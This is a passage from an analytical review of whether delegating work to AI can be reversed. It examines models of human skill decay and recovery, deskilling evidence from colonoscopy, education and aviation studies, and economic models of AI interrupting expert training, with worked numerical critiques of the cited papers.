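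This is indirect evidence about delegation, because the main results cover pay, hours, jobs, output and share prices, but not business investment. Stable employment could even mean that firms are putting off replacing their staff. But Reyes finds that employment falls in information, finance and professional services, and one would expect those exposed industries to keep their workers if firms were simply waiting.

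The effect of uncertainty may also depend on the type of investment. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, study US investment in general, not AI specifically. Spending on equipment and structures falls sharply in recessions, when uncertainty tends to be high, while research spending is much steadier. Their explanation is that uncertainty delays an investment if the firm can learn by waiting, but encourages it if the firm can only learn what the project is worth by investing. AI pilots are probably closer to research in this respect. A firm unsure about AI might therefore postpone a new building but start three pilots, so a fall in its total investment would be poor evidence that it was waiting to delegate.

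## Models in which the cost of return rises as human skill decays

Dixit's fixed reversal cost does not account for the gradual loss of human skill during a delegation. Two models from 2026 include this loss by treating a person's skill and the share of work given to AI as variables that affect each other. Neither model includes money, so they give a recovery time, which an organization would have to convert into a cost.

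### Skill and reliance that adapt to each other

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who faces a steady stream of similar tasks. The learner's skill θ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance, and p is the share of tasks the learner delegates. The AI system has a fixed skill θₐ. Work done with skill θ has a loss of (1 − θ)², so a smaller number means better work. Skill and delegation change as follows:

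dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what the learner gains by practicing on the remaining tasks, and Δpθ is what the learner forgets by delegating the others. Δ sets the strength of decay. In the second equation, delegation rises when the AI system does better work than the learner and falls when it does worse. κ sets the speed of this change. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1. The learner compares only current results and ignores how delegation affects future skill.

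If the share of tasks delegated, p, stays fixed, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) regardless of its starting level. With Δ = 2, a learner who always delegates a third of the tasks ends up with a skill of 0.5. This case has no hysteresis, because restoring the old share of practice eventually restores the old skill.

When p adapts, there are two stable states. In one the learner has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other the learner has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a saddle, a point where both rates of change are zero but from which almost any small push leads to one of the two stable states. Delegation stops changing when the learner is exactly as good as the AI system, so θ = θₐ at the saddle. Setting the first bracket to zero then gives

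p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

With Huang and Vishnoi's default values of θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this is 0.5/1.5, so the saddle is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third.

A boundary through the saddle separates two basins of attraction, the starting points that lead to full skill and those that lead to none. The boundary rises with skill, so experts can start by delegating more than beginners and still end with full skill. For a learner with a skill of 0.4, an approximate formula in the paper puts the boundary at about 24% delegation when κ is 3, the default. A learner at that skill who starts by delegating 20% of tasks ends with full skill, and one who starts at 30% ends with none.

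Better AI enlarges the low-skill basin. Delegation grows whenever the learner is less skilled than the AI system, so raising θₐ widens the range of skills at which delegation grows. The learner then practices less and falls further behind. If θₐ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of 11%. A learner who matches the AI system can then delegate only 11% of the work before sliding toward dependence, compared with a third when θₐ was 0.5.

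The damage also takes longer to show when the AI system is better. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI system may do better work with its help for a while, but eventually does worse work than they would have done without it. Any advantage is gone by the time the learner would have overtaken the AI system unassisted. For a learner with an initial skill of 0.4, overtaking it would take 0.7 time units if θₐ is 0.5 and nearly 11 if θₐ is 0.9. An organization that judged a delegation by current output could see nothing wrong for most of that time.

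### A threshold in AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar pair of equations for a whole population. H is human capability, D is the share of tasks people delegate, and K is the capability of AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD]

People learn at rate α from the tasks they keep and forget at rate β as they delegate other tasks. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in Dixit's model.) Delegation spreads when AI is more capable than people and when others are already delegating; γ is the sensitivity to the capability gap, and δ is the strength of peer pressure. The parameter ε, set at 0.01, is the capacity to relearn from nothing, for instance through schools and training programs.

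For any K below 1, these equations again have two stable states with a saddle point between them. At K = 1, the high-capability state stops being stable, and everyone who delegates at all ends up dependent.

Park and colleagues derived the paper's main threshold, a K of about 0.85, from simulations of 100 people who began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their work. The simulations ran for 200 steps, with random variation and AI failures in 5% of steps. Average capability at the end stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. The threshold is the value of K at which this average fell fastest. Changing the other parameters moved the threshold between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

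Because both states are stable below K = 1, the outcome also depends on the population's initial capability and level of delegation. In the paper's supplement, solutions of the equations that start at a capability of 0.95 and 2% delegation stay near full capability until K reaches 1. The figure of 0.85 therefore applies to a population that starts roughly where the simulated one did. A more skilled population that had delegated less would tip at a higher K.

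Park and colleagues estimate K for real systems by dividing the systems' scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by the scores of human experts. GPT-4 gets 0.86 and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gets 0.96. On this measure AI passed the threshold in March 2023, although a disputed bar exam result would lower GPT-4 to 0.83. Exam scores are weak evidence of how well AI does the work that people delegate. Park and colleagues treat the estimates as upper bounds and call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

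The simulations also cover rules that reserve some work for people. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI leaves average capability at 0.305, compared with 0.159 without the rule. This difference is the paper's "92% more capability", but average capability started at 0.8, so it still fell by more than 60%. That does not fit the introduction's claim that such a rule preserves "the majority of human capability". Capability stays above 0.5 only when the reserved share reaches 40%.

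With the simulations' baseline values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, the printed equations give an even lower capability, below 0.01, for a population that delegates 80% of its work. The equations probably differ from the simulations because they omit the assumption that AI can do only about 70% of tasks. With that limit, people who must do a fifth of the delegable work themselves would delegate 56% of all work, and the equations would give a capability of 0.26, close to the simulated result. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner who practices on only 20% of tasks settles at a skill of 0.11. Reserving one day a week for work without AI may therefore protect skill only where much of the remaining work is beyond AI's abilities.

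### Going back by choice and going back by rule

In both models, people in the low-skill basin do not return to doing the work by themselves. The AI system does it better than they can, so every comparison of results favors delegating more. But their skill grows back toward its maximum if a manager or regulator holds delegation at zero. The second equation then no longer applies, and the first becomes dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)² in one model and dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H) in the other, both of which are positive at any skill between 0 and 1.

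Neither of these equations includes AI capability, so better AI does not slow recovery under a ban. It does make a voluntary return less likely, and it raises the skill people need before the ban can safely end. With Huang and Vishnoi's defaults, the ban can end when skill reaches about 0.36 if people then resume delegating 20% of tasks, but skill must reach about 0.67 if they resume at 50%. In Park and colleagues' model with K at 0.9, people who had regained half their capability would start delegating more again as soon as they were allowed to.

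Huang and Vishnoi study three interventions that leave the choice with the learner. One makes learners reduce delegation faster whenever their own work turns out better than the AI system's. Another adds a cost λ to each delegated task to represent the future value of skill. The third penalizes AI-generated work that a teacher detects. All three enlarge the high-skill basin. For example, a cost of λ = 0.11 makes an AI system with a skill of 0.5 only as attractive as one with 0.4 and moves the saddle to a delegation level of 43%.

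These measures are much less useful to someone who has already lost the skill, whose own work has a loss near 1 while the AI system's has a loss of 0.25. Cutting back delegation faster after good results does not help, because this person has no good results. The charge on delegation, λ, would have to be at least 0.75 before delegation fell. Even certain detection raises the AI system's loss only to 0.5, which discourages delegation only among people with a skill above about 0.29. Mild incentives can keep people out of the low-skill basin, but getting them out takes a very large charge or an outright rule.

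Stopping AI use does not always reverse the loss of human capacity. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a person's capacity to adapt has a threshold that exists even when no AI is in use. If a period of heavy AI use pushes capacity below that threshold, it keeps shrinking to zero after the AI is gone. Recovery then requires direct investment in people, such as retraining, or a temporary change in the conditions that govern learning. The models differ on whether people can relearn the work just by doing it. For the benefits office, this determines whether it can hand files straight back to out-of-practice caseworkers or must send them on a course first.

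### How long recovery takes

Suppose people delegate everything for a time T, and a rule then stops all delegation. The first equation of each model determines the time R they need to regain half of full skill.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, skill under full delegation changes at the rate −Δθ²(1 − θ). As θ gets small, forgetting slows down sharply, and after a long delegation skill is roughly 1/(ΔT). Solving the recovery equation from a remaining skill θ_T up to one half gives

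R = 2 − ln[θ_T/(1 − θ_T)] − 1/(1 − θ_T) ≈ 1 + ln(ΔT).

Recovery time therefore grows with the logarithm of T, and delegating for ten times as long adds only about 2.3 time units.

In Park and colleagues' model, capability under full delegation falls exponentially, from 1 to H_T = e^(−βT). The recovery time is

R = 1/[α(1 + ε)] × ln[(1 + 2ε)(1 − H_T)/(H_T + ε)].

If relearning from nothing is impossible (ε = 0), this is close to (β/α)T for long delegations. With ε = 0.01, it instead levels off at ln(102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α.

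The table compares the three cases using illustrative figures. To put the models on one scale, it gives time in units of 1/α for Park and colleagues, with β/α set to 0.6, as in the simulations, and in the original units for Huang and Vishnoi, where the learning rate is 1. Huang and Vishnoi's learner starts at a skill of 0.9 because their equations produce no forgetting at exactly 1.

| Length of full delegation | Huang and Vishnoi | Park and colleagues, ε = 0 | Park and colleagues, ε = 0.01 |
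|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 60 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 600 | 4.6 |

If a time unit is three months, the first two rows represent delegations of 2.5 and 25 years. In the first model, recovery takes 11 months after the shorter delegation and 19 months after the longer one. In the second model, recovery also depends on ε, the capacity to relearn from nothing. If ε = 0, recovery takes 18 months after the shorter delegation and 15 years after the longer one. If ε = 0.01, it takes 13 and 14 months. A small capacity to relearn from nothing therefore matters much more after a long delegation than after a short one.

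In two of the three columns, most of the rise comes early. The first 10 units of delegation add more to the recovery time in Huang and Vishnoi's model than the next 90. Their general model also allows unused skill to fall to a positive default level instead of zero. With a default of 0.1, for example, recovery would never take more than about 3.1 units.

During recovery, people do worse work than the AI system would have done. This shortfall is the closest thing to a reversal cost in the first model. If one time unit of completely unskilled work counts as a loss of 1, the total loss before people match the AI system is about 1.2 after a delegation of 10 time units and 3.0 after 100.

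Park and colleagues give a much longer recovery time of about 1/(αε), which is 2,000 steps with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. The supplement repeats this figure for the time needed to climb from zero to half capability, but their own equation gives 92 steps. The longer figure assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at zero capability, whereas in the equation people learn faster as their capability grows. After 14 steps, capability reaches 0.01 and learning is almost twice as fast as at the start. Reducing ε to 0.001 would multiply 1/(αε) by ten but raise the recovery time from the equation only from 92 steps to 138.

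A sensitivity test elsewhere in the paper gives a figure close to the shorter one, with recovery times of 77.8 when ε is 0.01 and 28.0 when ε is 0.25. The formula gives nearly the same times, 77.7 and 27.9, if people start with a capability of 0.01.

The paper's claim that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover is also inconsistent with its own numbers. With β/α at 0.6, recovering half of full capability after ten years of total delegation takes less than six years, even if ε is zero. With the highest forgetting rate in the sensitivity tests and the baseline learning rate, it takes at most twenty years.

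Delegation is still nearly irreversible for people who are free to choose, since they stay in the low-skill state for as long as AI outperforms them. Under an enforced return, 4.6/α is the time a complete beginner takes to reach half capability. That could still be long if the skill is slow to learn or nobody is left to teach it, but the model gives no further reason to think a skill is harder to regain than to acquire.

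### What the data can support

Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate their model's parameters using four invented observations, but they do not fit it to real data. They also list findings that would count against the model, such as early reliance on AI having no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled. They simulated several variations, including noisy feedback, multiple skills and learning from AI output, and found two long-run states each time. This makes the pattern less likely to result from one particular formula, but all the variations assume that people delegate according to how well AI is currently doing.

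Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate β from published studies of students, doctors, pilots and GPS users. For each group, they calculate β = −ln(1 − decline)/time from one reported decline and one length of exposure. A 17% decline over four sessions, for example, gives 0.047 per session. Because each β is fitted to a single observation, the match is guaranteed and doesn't test the model, and they acknowledge that these fits have zero degrees of freedom. They also treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of capability, which is a strong assumption.

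These calibrations set the learning rate α to 1 by convention, so they provide no evidence about recovery. The simulations use different values, under which capability approaches zero if people delegate more than 62.5% of their work. With the calibrations' values, α = 1 and β = 0.047, that threshold would be about 95%.

The paper's main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fit the capability equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. With three shared parameters, the model has an R² of 0.946, so its fitted values account for nearly 95% of the variation in scores. Two simpler models fit more closely but use 16 and 30 parameters. Park and colleagues prefer their own model because it has a lower BIC, a measure that penalizes extra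 parameters and on which lower is better. Its BIC is 521, compared with 547 and 541 for the other two.

That comparison is probably unfair to the simpler models. Countries had very different scores in 2003, so the capability equation must use a separate starting value for each one. The paper doesn't count these values among its model's three parameters, but it does count the 15 country intercepts in the 16-parameter model. Counting 15 starting values would add about 69 to the BIC of the paper's model and put it last. The starting values would also explain much of the high R², because large differences between countries persist from one test to the next.

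Even if the model fit best in a fair comparison, that would provide little evidence about reversal. Internet use is a loose proxy for delegating mathematics, and nearly all the data are from before students had generative AI. The OECD average fell by 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. The paper notes that scores were already falling before then and that its analysis cannot establish causes. The fit also leaves out the equation for delegation, which the model needs to produce the two stable states and the threshold. Internet adoption only rose, so the data include no case of people returning to lower use.

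The fit produces a much lower learning rate, α = 0.013. If that is a yearly rate, as the data suggest, going from zero to half capability would take about 350 years. But the fitted forgetting rate is only 0.004, so ten years of total delegation would reduce capability by only 4%. With these values, skills change very slowly in both directions, so they don't support the claim that a decade of delegation takes centuries to undo.

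Both models describe individuals or population averages, not firms. A firm whose staff have lost a skill might hire people who still have it, and so could recover faster than any of its employees. It can also plan ahead, as in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), where a firm decides how much to involve workers in a task as AI improves. Involving workers who are less capable than the AI system lowers output now but raises their skill later, so the firm treats it as an investment. When AI is more reliable, human skill is needed less often, but workers also get fewer chances to practice it. Such a firm might keep workers practicing for the sake of later output, whereas Huang and Vishnoi's learner considers only current results.

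## Evidence on skill loss and on recovery after AI is withdrawn

In both models of skill decay, the cost of going back depends on how quickly people forget a skill and how quickly they relearn it. Researchers have tested doctors, students and pilots without the automation they had been using. The results give some idea of how far performance drops, but much less information about how long recovery takes.

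Performance can drop for several reasons when AI is withdrawn. Suppose the benefits office turns off its AI system for a day, and its caseworkers make more mistakes than they used to. An experienced caseworker may have forgotten some of the rules and need a refresher course. A recent recruit may never have learned them and need the full training. A third may know the rules but have stopped checking carefully because the system usually catches errors, and a warning might be enough. The reversal cost would differ between these cases, even though the day's error rate could be the same.

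### Doctors working without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers then switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

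The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% of the original rate. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

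The main criticism of the study is that AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods it compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which allowed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, says that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas for that reason alone. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase among the study's limitations. They also had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

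With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was more than they found without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4% they had found before the system arrived, although the drop from 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because exposure to AI may already have made the doctors in the comparison group worse. But a heavier schedule after the system arrived would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

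Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest a fairly similar explanation, that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They also argue that the passage of time is unlikely to explain the result, because experienced doctors' skills wouldn't change much in such a short period. That argument seems to count against rapid forgetting too.

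Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the drop as "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practice that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. The Polish doctors already worked without AI in 47% of colonoscopies in the second period. If AI did cause the drop, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

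Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating in a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, and they ask for clinical trials to test whether the effect is real. For now, a lapse in attention seems at least as likely as a loss of skill. If attention is the cause, a hospital that gave up AI might only need to warn its doctors and monitor their detection rates for a while, which would cost far less than retraining them.

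### Students who learned less

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practiced it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practiced with only their course books, others also had a GPT-4 chat interface similar to ChatGPT, and others also had a version that contained the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

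With the plain version of the chat interface, students scored 48% higher in practice than the book-only classes and 17% lower on the exam. The exam gap was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the book-only classes averaged 0.321. With the hint version, students scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam as the book-only classes. The most common message to the plain version was "What is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues tested it with that message, it was right only 51% of the time. Students who used the plain version didn't think they had learned less.

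These students learned less during the practice session. The gap is unlikely to reflect the loss of skills they already had, because the exam came straight after the practice. To close the gap, a school would have to teach the topic again, which would take little time for one session but could take a long time for several years of schooling.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, use 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 who started using AI at different times. After adoption, homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full penalty took about two years to appear. Unlike the Turkish trial, this study did not assign AI at random, so whatever led students to adopt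 it may also have affected their grades. Scores probably fell mostly because students never learned the material, though over two years they could also have forgotten some of what they knew.

These figures are a reason not to extrapolate from early losses. If scores fell 20% every six months, they would be 59% lower after two years. The losses on the entrance exams are much smaller than that, although the comparison is loose because these exams differ from the monthly ones.

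Huang and Vishnoi cite other studies, of writing and programming as well as mathematics, in which people worked better or faster with AI but then remembered less, applied less of what they had learned to new problems, or scored lower without it. The effects varied between users. Where people were learning something new with AI's help, the results provide little evidence of how quickly an expert forgets.

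### Pilots and the automated cockpit

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors have used AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they at least sometimes practiced with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, which shows pilots what control inputs to make. Most could still handle the aircraft well. When the pilots flew an arrival with neither aid, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses.

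The pilots navigated much less well. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one completed an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (an abandoned landing) without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six failed to fly the published heading afterward.

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment, so Casner and colleagues doubt that they had forgotten the procedures. Pilots made the serious errors when they failed to check their charts, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Those who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight also made more navigation errors, and this accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. The results suggest a mixture of lost skill and poor attention. A pilot who has stopped following the flight closely may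 need a new habit as well as more practice, and that habit can be hard to enforce when the automation seldom fails.

Manual control can deteriorate too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school, which looks more like lost skill than anything in the colonoscopy study. But long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so automation may not be the main reason they were out of practice.

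The two pilot studies can be reconciled because they measured performance differently. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviations from the landing path. A pilot could become noticeably less precise without making an error large enough for Casner and colleagues to count.

### Refresher training and relearning

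A retention test without automation gives clearer evidence of forgetting. As Casner and colleagues describe it, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them after four months without flying. Well-learned hand-eye skills survived, but the pilots had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations. Aviation rules reflect this difference by allowing pilots to go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, as long as they carry no passengers, while the limit for flying by instruments is six months.

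Deciding a disability claim is more like navigating than holding an aircraft steady, so the caseworkers' judgment might fade within months, even if they could still find information in the case files. This is only an analogy, since nobody in these experiments decided claims.

Refresher training works only if it covers the right things. Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument failures in the simulator without telling the pilots. Seven of the 16 pilots had said that they at least sometimes practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. With so few pilots, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, an annual drill in working without AI could leave an organization's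 staff prepared only for the situations they had rehearsed.

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of meaningless syllables and found that he could later relearn them in less time than he had first needed. Psychologists call the time saved "savings". Neither model of skill decay includes this effect. In both, the speed of learning without AI depends only on current skill, so an expert who has fallen to half of full skill improves no faster than a beginner who has just reached that level. If professional skills also show savings, the models overestimate recovery times for former experts and would be more accurate for people who never learned the work.

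The colonoscopy study can't show how large the savings are because its doctors kept alternating between days with and without AI, which left no period after AI in which to look for recovery. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it. Researchers could learn a lot about reversal costs by testing the doctors repeatedly after the AI period ended. A detection rate that returned to normal within days would suggest that attention had lapsed, while a slow improvement over months would suggest that the doctors were rebuilding a skill.

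### How little the decay rates can predict

Only some of the figures behind Park and colleagues' forgetting rates measure a decline. The 17% gap in the Turkish trial is an average difference between groups of students, each tested on topics they had just practiced. It doesn't measure forgetting over four sessions, so it can't give a decay rate per session. Park and colleagues also claim that students who kept up partial practice by using the hint version "recovered fully". Those students were a separate group that did about as well as the book-only classes throughout, so their results don't show recovery.

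The pilots' 38% failure rate matches the six out of 16 who failed to fly the published heading. It equals their loss of capability only if nearly all 16 could once do this correctly. All of them remembered considerable training in this kind of navigation, but Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for comparison. If four of the 16 would have made the same mistake at the start of their careers, the number who could do the task has fallen from 12 to 10, a loss of 17%.

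The estimate for satellite navigation users starts from a correlation of −0.68 between use of the technology and spatial memory over three years. Park and colleagues take this to be consistent with a decline of about 30%. But a strong correlation is compatible with a very small decline, because it measures only how closely two things move together.

The endoscopists' figures at least come from the same doctors before and after AI. Park and colleagues fit them with a forgetting rate of 2% a week, which gives the observed 21% fall after 12 weeks. But other patterns of skill loss fit that single observation equally well, as these illustrative calculations show.

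| Assumed path | Fall after 12 weeks | Fall after a year | Detection rate after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention drops once and stays lower | 21% | 21% | 22% |
| Skill declines toward a floor 30% below its starting level | 21% | 30% | 20% |
| Skill declines by 2% a week without limit | 21% | 65% | 10% |

The study ended after about three months with AI, so the 65% is extrapolated from the formula rather than observed. Even with constant decay, the confidence interval implies a fall of between 22% and 86% after a year. The estimate also assumes the doctors delegated every colonoscopy. They used AI for only 53%, and allowing for that in Park and colleagues' equation raises the forgetting rate to nearly 4% a week, before counting any relearning on the other days.

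A hospital planning for a possible return to unaided colonoscopy would budget very differently depending on how it assumed performance had declined. If attention had dropped once, the hospital might need some reminders and closer monitoring, whether it went back after three months or five years. If skill declined by 2% a week, every month of delay would add to the retraining, and after a year the hospital's most experienced doctors would find adenomas in only one patient in ten.

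## How automation can reduce the supply of future experts

A hospital can retrain a doctor who is out of practice, but not someone who never became a doctor. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that medical educators worry about "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never develop a skill at all.

Suppose the benefits office gives its AI system only the simple claims, which trainees used to decide, and keeps 300 experienced caseworkers for the hard ones. (These figures are also hypothetical.) Each caseworker spends five years as a trainee and then works for another 25, so the office used to take on 12 trainees a year, but now it takes on none. The number of experienced caseworkers stays at 300 for five years, because the existing trainees qualify as older colleagues retire. After that it falls by 12 a year.

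After ten years, with 240 experienced caseworkers left, the office takes the simple claims back and starts hiring trainees again. The number of experienced caseworkers still falls for five more years, to 180, because new trainees take five years to qualify. If the office hires only 12 trainees a year, as it did before, it won't have 300 experienced caseworkers again until 40 years after it first stopped hiring. Hiring more trainees would speed up the recovery but wouldn't prevent the five-year decline.

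Economists have recently modeled how AI could interrupt training in this way. Their papers are about growth and learning rather than reversal, but they are relevant to it because an organization that can't hire experts elsewhere needs a full training period to replace a missing cohort, however much it spends.

### Learning beside an expert

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices acquire tacit knowledge (practical judgment that nobody can fully write down) by working beside an expert. A novice who works with an expert of skill q has skill q in the next period.

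Production involves N routine tasks. Machines do I of them with productivity m, and novices do the rest with a lower productivity h. The expert's output is

q × m^I × h^(N − I)

and each expert who produces anything needs N − I novices, which is more than one. Because the two generations are the same size, there are too few novices for every expert, and the least skilled experts get none. Their skills die out while the best experts' skills multiply, so output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per period. The exponent θ is between 0 and 1, and it is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

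Novices would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow, since a bank can't check or repossess tacit knowledge. They can pay only by accepting low wages, and wages can't go below zero. Novices who work with the best experts already earn nothing, so they can't offer more. If a machine can do some of the novices' tasks better, these experts use the machine instead and ignore most of the value of the lost training to later generations.

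In Ide's illustrative figures, N is 2.7, I is 1, θ is 0.5 and machines are twice as productive as novices. 59% of experts take on novices, and each of these experts has 1.7. Automating another 0.5 of the tasks reduces the number of novices per expert to 1.2. All novices still have jobs because 83% of experts now take them on, but 29% of novices learn from experts who previously weren't good enough to take on novices.

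Output rises by 68% immediately, partly because machines do the work better and partly because more experts are producing. But growth falls from 30% a period to just under 10%. Judging by the discount rate, a period is about ten years, so annual growth falls from roughly 2.7% to 0.9%.

The table sets output without the extra automation at 100 in every period. The second row is an additional calculation from the same equations, for an economy that returns the tasks to novices at that point.

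| Periods since automation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation continues | 168 | 141 | 119 | 100 | 84 |
| Novices take the tasks back | 100 | 84 | 71 | 59 | 50 |

Reversal has no switching cost here, but it always cuts output by about 41% at first. Growth then returns to its old rate, and output overtakes what it would have been if AI had kept the tasks after about three periods (30 years). Output never catches up with the path on which novices always did the tasks. An economy that reverses after one period stays 16% below that path, because its experts learned from worse mentors and pass on what they know. To close the gap, the best experts would have to train more novices than they did before automation.

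A far-sighted planner would still reverse the extra automation because, at the discount rate in Ide's example, it lowers the total value of present and future output by about 17.5%, even before counting the cost of the machines. The experts would not reverse it, since in this model they prefer machines even when novices are free.

### When automation speeds up learning

Automation can also let experts train more people, because an expert who spends less time supervising each project can run more projects and work with more novices. In an extension of the model, Ide lets M be the supervision time that one project needs. An expert then works with (N − I)/M novices, and growth depends on this number. Automation reduces both N − I and M, so its effect on growth depends on which falls proportionally more.

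If supervision time adds up across tasks, the number of novices always falls, however productive the machines are, because each newly automated task shifts some of the expert's limited time from novices to machines. The number can rise only if speeding up some tasks saves more than those tasks' own hours, and if machines are much more productive than novices. How much more productive they must be depends on η, a parameter that determines how supervision time combines across tasks. With η at 0.5 and the same extra automation as before, machines would have to be more than eight times as productive as novices, which better AI could eventually achieve.

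Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than this scale effect. He also shows that automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does not slow the spread of knowledge. The benefits office might safely let AI sort the mail, for example, while trainees keep deciding simple claims.

### Whether experts still want apprentices

In Ide's example, every novice finds a mentor. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask whether a single expert would still find it profitable to train anyone. Firms are reluctant to pay for skills an employee can take to a competitor, so they recover the cost of training from the work juniors do while learning. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less to offer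 in exchange for training.

AI can also make a fully trained person more valuable, which pulls in the other direction. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects with an "expertise leverage ratio", the value of a graduate who works with AI divided by what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below that, experts have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeships altogether. (In another version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo instead compare the graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.)

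For example, if AI alone produces 100 and a graduate with AI produces 300, the ratio is 3 and training is safe. If AI alone improves to 120 and the graduate stays at 300, the ratio falls to 2.5 and training is no longer guaranteed. The graduate still produces far more than AI alone, so training can be at risk long before expertise stops being useful. This model is closer than Ide's to the missing cohort in the benefits office, because some people might get no training at all.

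### Knowledge that nobody adds to

Some expertise depends on a shared stock of knowledge as well as on individual mentors. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can afford. People who study a problem gain both kinds of knowledge, and some of what they learn adds to the general knowledge available to everyone else.

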